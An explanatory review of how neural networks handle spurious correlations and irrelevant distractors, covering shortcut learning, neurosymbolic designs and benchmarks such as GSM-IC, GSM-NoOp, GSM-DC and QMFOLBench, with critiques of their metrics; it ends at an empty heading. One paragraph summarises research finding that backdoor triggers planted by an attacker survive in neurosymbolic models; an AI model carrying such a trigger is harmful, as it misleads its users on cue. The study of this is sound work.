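# Do structural priors and reasoning layers make neural networks robust to spurious and distracting inputs?

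## What are spurious cues, distracting inputs and structural priors?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with known answers and adjusts the parameters until the average error is low. Image classifiers are trained this way, and so are language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text and can then answer questions. Both often do well on new examples that resemble the training data but fail on others that a person would find no harder. Sometimes the cause is a feature that merely accompanied the right answer during training, or an irrelevant remark in the question.

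Some proposed remedies use structural priors. A structural prior is an assumption about the task that the designer builds into the network's architecture (the layout of its computations) or output format, so that the network does not have to learn it in training.

### Two kinds of failure

A standard example of a misleading feature is the grass around a cow. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger three photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another cow by the water, the closest label was "mammal". In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) used a thought experiment to show that if most training pictures of cows show green pasture and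 most pictures of camels show desert, a network can reach a low error by classifying green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels.

Beery and colleagues also measured how much worse a classifier does at new locations. They trained it on pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras biologists use to monitor wildlife, at ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine other locations in the same region, with the same species. Cropping every picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice the rate at old ones, so the wider scenery cannot be the whole explanation for the gap.

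A link like the one between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but is not part of the task and may not hold in new data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two sources of such correlations. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do. Others come from data collection, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. Which features count as spurious depends on what the user wants. For someone sorting the same pictures by habitat, the bird would be the spurious feature.

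Irrelevant remarks are a different matter. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took school arithmetic problems and added one sentence to each. In one of them Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24. The added sentence puts the age of Claire's father, twenty years ago, at three times Jessica's. The answer is still 24, but the language models of the time made many more errors once such sentences were there. Newer models have not escaped the problem: Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, still found significant sensitivity. (People have it too. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of children and of some adults.)

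A distractor is content that leaves the correct answer unchanged. The sentence about Claire's father is a connected distractor because it involves Jessica's age, which the solution depends on. In a problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples, the remark that Liz has 4 peaches is a disconnected distractor.

The cow classifier has learned the wrong rule, and an ordinary test set won't reveal this because it comes from the same source as the training pictures. The arithmetic model may well have the right method, since it can solve the problem without the extra sentence, but it applies that method to the wrong information. A tester can see this by comparing accuracy with and without the sentence. The difference, in percentage points, is the robustness drop. The two problems may also need different fixes. Shi and colleagues raised accuracy by telling the model in the prompt to feel free to ignore irrelevant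 information, but there is no obvious way to give that advice to an image classifier whose parameters already associate grass with cows.

Spurious cues and distracting inputs can overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that most benchmarks at the time contained only information that the solution needed. A model trained on such problems could have learned the pattern that every number in the text belongs in the calculation. That pattern would be a spurious correlation, and it would fail when a problem included a distractor.

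### Why ordinary training permits shortcuts

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the examples together, a principle with the name empirical risk minimisation. Nothing in that objective separates a cause of the answer from a companion of the answer. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with three variables. X₁ is a random quantity with variance σ². The quantity to predict, Y, equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ². X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. So X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is one of its effects. The least-squares prediction of Y from both is

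Ŷ = X₁ · 1/(σ² + 1) + X₂ · σ²/(σ² + 1).

For σ² = 10, this puts a weight of about 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the effect. These weights are correct for data of this kind, since a predictor that uses only the cause has a mean squared error of 10, and adding the effect reduces it to about 0.9. Now suppose that in a new setting X₂ no longer depends on Y and is fixed at one million, a change that Arjovsky and colleagues explicitly allow. The prediction is then roughly 900,000 whatever Y is, while the rule Ŷ = X₁ works exactly as well as before.

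Similarly, grass is an easy, low-noise indicator of cows in pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains that networks come to depend on spurious features even when relevant ones are available, partly because the spurious features may be simpler to learn or the relevant ones may be noisier.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe many such cases as shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separate the two classes, so the data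 don't determine which rule the network should learn. A small fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit is connected to every pixel, learned location. Its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the class.

Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut. Such a network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so it cannot easily base its answer on location. Here the structural prior works as its designers hope, but its protection can be narrow. The filters can still respond to texture, and Geirhos and colleagues also describe a picture of a cat with the texture of an elephant, which standard networks label as an elephant.

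Arjovsky and colleagues change the training objective instead of the architecture. They keep the data in separate groups by source (say, one country where 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture and another where 90% do) and look for a representation for which the same classifier is best in every group. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that, with a linear classifier on top of the representation, this method can miss the invariant predictor even with infinitely many training groups.

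### Splitting a model into perception and reasoning

To compare the structural proposals, we can write the model as r(g(x)), where x is the raw input. The perception part g turns pixels or text into symbols or numbers, and the reasoning part r computes the answer from them. We can split any layered network this way at any layer, so the notation is informative only when the designer has fixed what the intermediate values mean or what r may do with them.

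Neurosymbolic models, which combine a learned g with symbolic reasoning, do both. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a standard form in which g is a "concept extractor" and r an "inference layer". For a probabilistic version, with c for the concepts and K for the rules,

p(y | x; K) = Σ_c p(y | c; K) · p(c | x).

The model adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to the answer y under the rules. In one of their examples, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. From a camera image, g assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability that the car must stop is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Training adjusts g but not the rule.

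For a word problem, g could translate the text into equations and r could solve them.

### Where the structure can sit

The proposals differ in how much the designer fixes and how much training still has to find.

| Place of the structure | What the designer fixes | What the model still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| In the connections | Which parts of the input can exchange information, and how | What they exchange, and how the answer follows |
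| In r, as a solver with given rules | The rules and the procedure that applies them | g |
| In r, as a solver that learns its rules | The procedure and the general form of the rules | g and the rules |
| Outside the model, as a tool | The tool | How to translate the input into the tool's language |
| In a required output format | The form of the intermediate result | What to put into it |

Several architectures build structure into their connections. One is the transformer, which today's language models use. It divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and revises these vectors through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the network scores every token available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of their vectors.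 Attention is a weak prior because almost any token can draw on any other, and training determines which ones do.

A graph network is stricter because information moves only along the edges of its input graph. For a word problem, the graph might have a node for each quantity and an edge between any two quantities that a sentence relates. In each round, every node updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors, so after k rounds it can hold information from at most k edges away. A missing edge therefore blocks direct influence between two nodes, which is useful only if the right edges are missing. Object slots apply a related idea to images. The network has to divide the scene among a small set of vectors, ideally one per object, and later layers read those vectors instead of the pixels.

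Solvers with given rules include DeepProbLog and SMTLayer. DeepProbLog is a logic programming language that accepts the outputs of neural networks as uncertain facts. *Learning Modulo Theories* (Fredrikson, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SMTLayer, which is built around an existing constraint solver. SMTLayer rounds the outputs of g to true or false, passes them to the solver with the designer's formulas, and returns values that satisfy the formulas. When the answer is wrong during training, the solver identifies which outputs of g conflict with the correct answer, and the update moves those outputs toward the opposite value. SATNet, an earlier system, contains a smooth approximation of a constraint solver but is not given the rules, so it has to infer them from examples while g learns to read the images.

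With an outside tool, the reasoning happens in a separate program. In one prompting method that Shi and colleagues tested, the language model writes a few lines of Python and an ordinary interpreter runs them.

An output format often couples g to a solver or tool. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) give a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) two rows of handwritten digits and ask for the two numbers in a fixed form, such as "Answer: 640, 280". A short script converts the numbers into bits for a logic circuit that encodes the rules of addition. The circuit receives only these bits, not the ink, background or spacing of the digits, and returns 920.

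### The hope and the worry

Let x′ be the input x with a different background or an extra sentence. If g(x′) = g(x), then r(g(x′)) = r(g(x)) for any r, because r receives only the output of g. An exact r can also offer some protection when g(x′) differs from g(x). Suppose a language model translates the apple problem into a program and includes a line that sets Liz's peaches to 4. The line that adds up the apples does not refer to the peaches, so the result is still correct. But if the model includes the peaches in the sum, the interpreter will add them as written and the result will be wrong.

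Chen and colleagues report results that partly fit the hope. They trained a vision-language model end to end to compute the XOR of three handwritten binary digits (whether the number of ones is odd) from images. It scored 99.8% on three digits but about 50%, chance level, on five and seven. Their version with a circuit for r scored 97% on three digits, 73% on five and 60% on seven. The circuit's rule was correct throughout, and the losses came from g, which misread more images as the number of digits grew.

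Training still shapes g, so g can also learn the spurious correlation itself and pass it on as symbols, which is a worse problem than misreading. Fredrikson and colleagues found this with pictures of equations of the form ax + b = c. In the training equations, a and b were always the same digit and x was always odd; the test equations had neither restriction. When g received each digit as a separate image, the model with SMTLayer solved 98.2% of the test equations, against 24.1% for a conventional network. When g received the whole equation as one image, both models solved 25.4%. The solver had the same correct formulas both times, but only in the second case did g receive the matching digits together, and its output came to depend on the match.

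Results are similar for cues that an attacker plants deliberately. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) reports that the neural part of neurosymbolic models still learns the attacker's trigger, and that the symbolic part stops only outputs that contradict the rules. Rules can also conceal an error in g. In the driving example of Marconato and colleagues, a network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still stops the car whenever it should, because the rules require stopping for both. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which wrong concepts satisfy the rules and produce the right training answers. The error appears only when a new rule treats pedestrians and red lights differently.

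## Which tests measure robustness to irrelevant and spurious content?

A distraction test compares accuracy with and without a distractor, so it must ensure that the distractor doesn't change the correct answer. A test for spurious correlations needs data in which the correlation no longer holds. Waterbirds, for example, consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes. The scene matches the bird in most training pictures, but many test pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. CLEVR-Hans uses computer-drawn solids, with a colour or material that accompanies a class in training but not at test time. rsbench, a collection of tasks for neurosymbolic models, also checks the concepts behind the answer.

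Most of the tests for language models concern distraction. GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp start from GSM8K, a public collection of nearly 8,800 school arithmetic problems. Yang and colleagues generate GSM-DC's problems from graphs of quantities. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces QMFOLBench, a set of logic puzzles in plain English. CLUTRR, an older test, consists of short stories about families, each with a question about how two members are related.

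| Test | What changes | Are the distractors connected? | Why the answer should stay the same | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC | One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem | Some are | The designers checked by hand | Final answer, per problem and across all variants |
| GSM-NoOp | One extra statement that looks relevant | Mostly | The designers' judgement; the problems are not public | Final answer |
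| GSM-DC | Extra quantities | Mostly | The solution path in the graph stays fixed | Steps, path and final answer |
| QMFOLBench | Up to 20 extra rules | Yes | A formal definition, plus a check by a theorem prover | "True", "false" or "unknown" |
| CLUTRR | Extra family facts | Some are | The family tree is known | The relation |
| Waterbirds | Match between bird and background | Does not apply | The bird keeps its label | Accuracy in the worst group |
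| CLEVR-Hans | Colour or material that went with the class | Does not apply | The rule for each class is fixed | Accuracy with and without the link |
| rsbench | Varies by task | Does not apply | The rules are known | Concepts as well as answers |

The assurances in the fourth column differ a lot in strength. The strictest is in QMFOLBench. Let P be the premises of a puzzle and r an extra rule that shares some terms with them. Zheng and colleagues count r as a distractor only if, for every possible conclusion C,

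label of C given P = label of C given P and r.

A language model then turns the logic into English. To catch errors in the wording, a language model translates the English back into logic and a theorem prover confirms the label. The two tests that began this line of work on language models relied on people's judgement instead.

### GSM-IC

Shi and colleagues drew 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set and kept 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty of these need two steps and the others need up to seven. Just before the question, they inserted an irrelevant sentence from a template, such as one giving somebody's shoe size. They varied the sentence's topic, the person in it (a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, or a stranger), and whether its number was within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution. The combinations gave 58,052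 problems.

Shi and colleagues ran a sample of 4,000 problems on two OpenAI models from 2022, so the scores are now dated. With a chain-of-thought prompt, which has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with an extra sentence. Its macro accuracy with this prompt, a stricter measure that counts an original problem as solved only if the model solves every variant of it, was 6.0%. No prompting method raised macro accuracy above 45%.

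Macro accuracy depends on the number of variants per problem, which was about 40 in the sample. A model that solved each variant with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, would solve all 40 only about 30% of the time. So a macro accuracy of 6% doesn't mean that 94% of the problems had become hard.

With the same model and prompt, accuracy varied with the kind of irrelevant sentence added to the problem. It was 63.1% when the sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. It was 68.3% when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem and 76.6% when it mentioned a stranger. The size of the number in the sentence made less difference (70.2% against 74.6%).

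Yang and colleagues object that GSM-IC adds only one distractor, uses short solutions and gives no control over how the distractor connects to the rest of the problem. Shi and colleagues also picked problems that their methods could solve, which is why the 95.0% is so much higher than the 60.3% that the same prompt scored on a GSM8K development set. The model probably only just solved some of these problems, and almost any rewording would have made it fail a few. Part of the drop may therefore be unrelated to the distractor's irrelevance.

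### GSM-Symbolic and its NoOp set

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates whose names and numbers can be changed, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, showing them eight worked examples before each new problem. For the NoOp ("no operation") set, they added a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer to the templates.

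In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies for $291, and the question includes the detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The larger o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

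In 2024, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on GSM-Symbolic to 63.1% on NoOp, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and that of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80.7% to 18.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues then replaced the eight worked examples with eight versions of the same problem, without the distractor. This should have shown the models which numbers to use, but it made no clear difference for some of them. Others, which were weaker on ordinary problems, improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as a sign that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally.

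Some of the smaller models' scores are doubtful. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version have different scores on GSM8K (55.8% and 76.0%) but identical scores on GSM-Symbolic and NoOp, down to the standard deviations. The same is true of Gemma-7b and its tuned version. Two different models are very unlikely to have scores that match so closely, so some rows were probably copied by mistake.

A forum post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), describes a March 2026 rerun of the NoOp test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distractor for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, and 945 were usable. All three models did worse on these, and the post describes the drop as almost the same as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the distractors truly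 irrelevant. On those 117, the drops were between 0 and 2 percentage points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

One rejected distractor stated that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change his points total. One accepted distractor mentioned a discount for buying 50 or more anchors in a problem about a smaller purchase. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* argues that it was reasonable for the models to treat a fact in the question as relevant. This argument is persuasive for the basketball problem but less so for the kiwi problem, since small kiwis still count toward the total. The 2024 scores may well reflect both real mistakes and defensible readings, and nobody outside Apple can determine the proportion of each while the problems remain private.

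### The measures

Write A_clean for accuracy on the original inputs and A_pert for accuracy on the perturbed ones. Then

robustness drop = A_clean − A_pert

relative drop = (A_clean − A_pert) / A_clean.

The relative drop is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses. Shi and colleagues report "normalised accuracy", A_pert / A_clean, which is one minus the relative drop. Papers do not always distinguish relative drops from drops in percentage points. The abstract of *GSM-Symbolic* reports a drop of "up to 65%", which matches Phi-3-mini's fall of 65.7 points, from 83.7% on GSM8K to 18.0% on NoOp. The relative drop is 78%. Both figures include the effect of changing the names and numbers. The fall is 62.7 points when measured from GSM-Symbolic, which has the new names and numbers but no distractor.

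For spurious correlations the usual measure is worst-group accuracy. The tester divides the test data into groups g, one for each combination of class and spurious feature, and takes the lowest accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of A_g.

Suppose a classifier recognises 98% of cows on grass and 40% of cows on beaches, and 95% of the cows in the test set are on grass. Its average accuracy on cows is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. To divide the test set into these groups, the tester has to know the spurious feature in advance.

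All these measures look only at the answer. A model can also reach the right answer by a wrong route, and Yang and colleagues therefore score three things in each solution, each as 1 or 0:

- Step accuracy is 1 if every equation is correct and uses only quantities that the solution has already defined.
- Path accuracy is 1 if the solution uses every quantity it needs and no others, whether or not the arithmetic is right.
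- Answer accuracy is 1 if the final answer is right.

In the problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples, where Liz's peaches are the distractor, a solution that works out something about the peaches and then correctly answers 12 would have an answer accuracy of 1 and a path accuracy of 0. In GSM-DC, answer accuracy can also exceed path accuracy because of guessing. All its arithmetic is modulo 5, meaning that only the remainder after division by five counts, so 4 × 4 is 1. With only five possible answers, a blind guess at the answer is right one time in five, while a blind guess at a whole chain of equations is almost never right.

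### How a score can mislead

A weak model has little accuracy to lose. In the 2024 results, Gemma2b had the smallest drop from GSM-Symbolic to NoOp, 3.5 points, but it solved only 8.2% of the GSM-Symbolic problems. This effect can reverse a ranking, as it does for two other models in the same results.

| | Model A (Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1) | Model B (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM-Symbolic | 30.5% | 94.9% |
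| Accuracy on NoOp | 10.1% | 63.1% |
| Robustness drop | 20.4 points | 31.8 points |
| Relative drop | 67% | 34% |

Model B is the better choice for problems with irrelevant details, even though model A has the smaller robustness drop. Distractors cut model B's accuracy by one third and model A's by two thirds. Model B is also far more accurate on both sets, and its accuracy with distractors is twice model A's accuracy without them.

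The relative drop can also understate a loss when guessing alone gives substantial accuracy. On a test with three equally common labels, guessing gives about 33%. A model that falls from 40% to 34% has a relative drop of only 15%, yet it has lost nearly all of its advantage over guessing. Reporting both accuracies and the chance level beside any drop is safest.

Added text also makes the input longer, which alone might lower accuracy. A control for this is to add a similar amount of text that is easier to ignore. GSM-IC comes close to doing so, since its on-topic and off-topic variants both add one sentence. The 17.6-point accuracy gap between them therefore comes mostly from content. Accuracy with the off-topic sentences is still 14.3 points lower than on the original problems, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from other causes, including the way Shi and colleagues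 picked the problems. The control matters more when a benchmark adds more than one sentence, as GSM-DC does with up to fifteen distractors.

Sometimes the added text makes the question ambiguous, so that the "wrong" answer is a fair reading. In one problem used by Shi and colleagues, Kim plants cherry pits and sells some of the saplings, and the question is how many "she" has left. Adding a sentence about Kim's mother meant that "she" could be either woman, so they replaced it with "Kim". Other cases are harder to fix. In the 2026 rerun, two models audited the distractors for ambiguity. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of them and a Claude Opus model kept 36%. Their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drops were near zero under either auditor. However, a distractor that one strong model recognises as irrelevant is likely to be one that other strong models can ignore, so the audit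 may have removed hard distractors along with ambiguous ones, and human readers would be a better check.

Test problems may also have appeared in a model's training data. GSM8K has been public since 2021. If a model has memorized some of the original problems, its clean score is too high and its drop looks too large, because memorization helps less with the altered version. Training on the altered version makes the drop look too small. GSM-IC is also public, and a model trained on it might have learned to ignore sentences about shoe sizes without becoming harder to distract in general.

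New numbers reduce the problem of memorization only if the new problems are as easy as the old ones. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov point to a GSM-Symbolic template whose original problem has 62 toys and whose new versions have 100 to 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers nearer the original. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's full 5.9-point drop from GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic, although the estimate rests on one template. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez compared the two full sets and confirmed that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic are systematically larger than those in GSM8K. This should not affect the comparison between GSM-Symbolic and NoOp,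 since both use the same templates.

Small samples give imprecise estimates of accuracy. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 89% to 98%, and at 50 of 100 the interval is about 40% to 60%. Generating 50 versions of each problem adds less precision than 50 times as many separate problems would, because a model that fails one version tends to fail the others. Długosz and colleagues accounted for this by letting difficulty vary by template. They reran 20 of the original models, all with under 30 billion parameters, and found a significant change from GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic in only 8. When they also controlled for the size of the numbers, the change remained significant in 4.

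Mirzadeh and colleagues had already replied to the earlier criticism in ICLR Blogposts. They accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem solves it whatever names it contains, so answers shouldn't be treated as weighted coin tosses. This is a reasonable point about what variation between versions means, but it doesn't establish that a model's average accuracy fell.

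Długosz and colleagues did not examine the NoOp drops. Chance cannot explain GPT-4o's drop, though ambiguity might. Even if its scores came from only 100 questions each, the interval on NoOp would run from about 53% to 72%, far below the 94.9% it scored without distractors. The 2026 rerun found near-zero drops, but it used 117 questions. A score of 95% on that many has an interval of about 89% to 98%, so the rerun could easily have missed a real drop of a few points.

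## How does accuracy fall as irrelevant facts are added?

GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp add only one statement to each problem, so they don't measure how accuracy falls as more are added. Four studies add more, with up to 15 extra quantities, 20 or 128 extra rules, or roughly a thousand extra passages. Accuracy falls at different rates in these studies, and some models lose hardly any.

### Up to fifteen extra quantities

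Yang and colleagues build each GSM-DC problem from a graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. The arrows never form a loop, so the generator can work through the quantities in order and find the steps that lead to the answer. It then adds distractors as new nodes. Some have a fixed value, and others depend on existing nodes, often ones that the solution uses. No arrow runs from a distractor into the solution, so the distractors cannot change the answer.

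In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. One distractor defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of those three quantities, which the solution doesn't need even though the distractor mentions every quantity it uses.

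Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with 2 to 5 steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. The prompt contained five worked examples and a list of which quantities could depend on which. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

Both models start with low accuracy, and distraction may not be the main reason. Step accuracy requires every equation to be right, and the arithmetic is modulo 5, which is unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues show one failure in which GPT-4o-mini picked exactly the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0 instead of 4. The experiment always includes distractors, so it cannot show how many of these errors the models would have made without them.

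### Does the error follow a power law?

Yang and colleagues describe the decline with a formula. If E is the error rate and m the number of distractors, then roughly

E ∝ m^δ,

where a larger δ means that the error grows faster. For Grok-3-Beta they give a δ of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems, and they conclude that distractors do more harm when the solution is longer.

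The second exponent does not fit their own accuracies. Grok-3-Beta's error at five steps rises from 57% to 81%, which gives

δ = ln(81/57) / ln 15 ≈ 0.13.

With δ = 0.49, the error would grow by a factor of 15^0.49, or about 3.8. Starting from 57%, it would pass 100% at the fourth distractor and reach 215% at the fifteenth. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so no model that starts at 57% can have a δ above 0.21 over this range. Sampling noise is too small to explain the mismatch, because δ is only 0.23 even with the low end of the 95% interval for the first error rate and the high end for the last.

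A fitted curve need not pass through the endpoints, but one with an exponent of 0.49 that ended at 81% would have to start at about 21%, far from the observed 57%. The paper gives no fitting method, constant of proportionality or measure of how well the curve matches the data, and it does not specify which of the three accuracies it uses to calculate E. Final answers were right more often than whole solutions, so an error rate based on answers would start lower and could grow by a larger factor. That might explain the exponent of 0.49, but this is a guess. The formula also implies zero error when there are no distractors, which is not true of any of these models.

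Accuracy on five-step problems did fall a lot between one distractor and fifteen. The claim about longer solutions is plausible too, but these exponents are poor evidence for it. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, Grok-3-Beta's 43% and 19% correspond to 84% and 72% per step, and accuracy on a two-step problem would fall from 71% to 51%. That is a relative drop of 28%, compared with 56% for the five-step problem, although the distractors do the same harm to every step. Yet δ would be 0.19 for the shorter problem and 0.13 for the longer one. The exponent shrinks with length here because the longer problem starts closer to 100% error.

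### Training on distractors, and searching for a better solution

Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. They varied the number of distractors in the training problems, then tested each resulting model on new problems, some with 16 to 22 steps. The figures below are step accuracies in per cent.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, with distractors |
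|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 13.2 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 6.9 |
| Some | 69.4 | 65.8 | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 18.6 |
| A mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.3 |

The first row is the clearest evidence so far that a training set can make a model distractible. A model trained only on problems in which every quantity mattered lost 46 points of accuracy when some quantities were irrelevant. In 59% of the problems with distractors, it used the wrong set of quantities, whether or not its arithmetic was right. We would expect this if it had learned the spurious rule that every number belongs in the calculation. Training with many distractors reduced the loss to about 4 points without lowering accuracy on clean problems.

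The other rows are harder to interpret. Training with few or some distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems by more than 12 points, and on the longest problems it gave lower accuracy than training with none. This is surprising because the "few" set has no distractors in problems with 11 or more steps and so overlaps heavily with the clean set. Some of the difference may be variation between training runs. The benefit of training on the mixture also disappears quickly beyond the training range. At 16 steps the model trained on the mixture scored 33.3% and the clean-trained model 22.0%, but at 17 steps they scored 20.7% and 21.0%. Since the test problems use the same sentence templates as the training problems, the results can't show whether the model would ignore irrelevant facts in ordinary prose.

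Training updated every parameter in all these versions. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, produced less robust models.

Adding a search at test time raised accuracy a little further. The trained model generated several continuations for each step, and a second model, trained to detect the first error in a solution, selected which ones to keep. On the longest problems, this raised the best version's accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2%. The clean-trained model barely improved on problems of familiar length (35.9% to 36.4%), probably because it generated too few good steps for the search to choose from.

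### Twenty connected rules

QMFOLBench tests stronger models. One of its puzzles might include the rule that every student who has passed the comprehensive exam and is enrolled in the capstone course is eligible to graduate. Zheng and colleagues make distractors either by copying such a rule and replacing one of its terms with a new one, or by writing a new rule that links an existing term with one to four new ones. The copies in particular closely resemble the relevant rules. Each column below covers 576 puzzles and gives accuracy in per cent.

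| Model | 0 rules | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.65 | 99.31 | 98.61 | 98.78 | 98.78 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.09 | 98.26 | 97.40 | 96.88 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.22 | 94.10 | 92.19 | 89.58 | 87.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92.36 | 92.19 | 90.97 | 89.06 | 89.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, not thinking | 87.67 | 82.64 | 73.09 | 71.53 | 66.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.94 | 82.12 | 78.99 | 76.56 | 76.56 |
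| Qwen3-32B | 76.74 | 69.62 | 61.98 | 58.68 | 50.35 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.06 | 63.02 | 60.94 | 54.86 | 54.69 |

Accuracy without distractors is a poor guide to accuracy with them. Qwen3.5-27B starts almost five points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking and ends two points behind it. The top two models barely move. Gemini 3.1 Pro goes from 2 wrong answers to 7, and GPT-5.4 from 11 to 21, differences small enough to be chance. They may simply find these puzzles too easy for the test to reveal a weakness. They are also the most recent frontier models in any of the four studies on distractor counts, none of which tests a later one. (*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* did test Claude Opus 4.6, but with a single distractor.)

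For most of the models whose accuracy falls, the decline is fairly even. If it were perfectly linear, a quarter of the total loss would occur over the first five rules. The actual share is 23% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking, 27% for Qwen3-32B, 33% for Qwen3.5-27B and 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose accuracy levels off after fifteen rules.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the longer prompt caused the drop. Twenty rules add about 603 tokens, so they appended 600 tokens of placeholder text to the puzzles without distractors and ran Qwen3-32B again. It scored 75.69%, about one point below its original 76.74%, whereas adding twenty rules had lowered its score by 26 points. The content of the rules therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop in this model. Because the placeholder text contained no rules, the control does not show which property of the content matters. Twenty rules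 about something unrelated would have been a more informative comparison.

A puzzle's subject can affect accuracy more than distractors do. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking solved 96.67% of the puzzles about universities but only 77.92% of those about mathematics, which had the same logical structures. One mathematics puzzle included the false premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2. The model added the outside fact that Mersenne numbers (one less than a power of 2) are odd, and concluded that no natural number was a Mersenne number. The right answer was "unknown", because the premises did not mention oddness. Adding outside facts in this way lowered the model's accuracy by about 19 points, while twenty distractor rules lowered it by less than 3.

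### 128 disconnected rules

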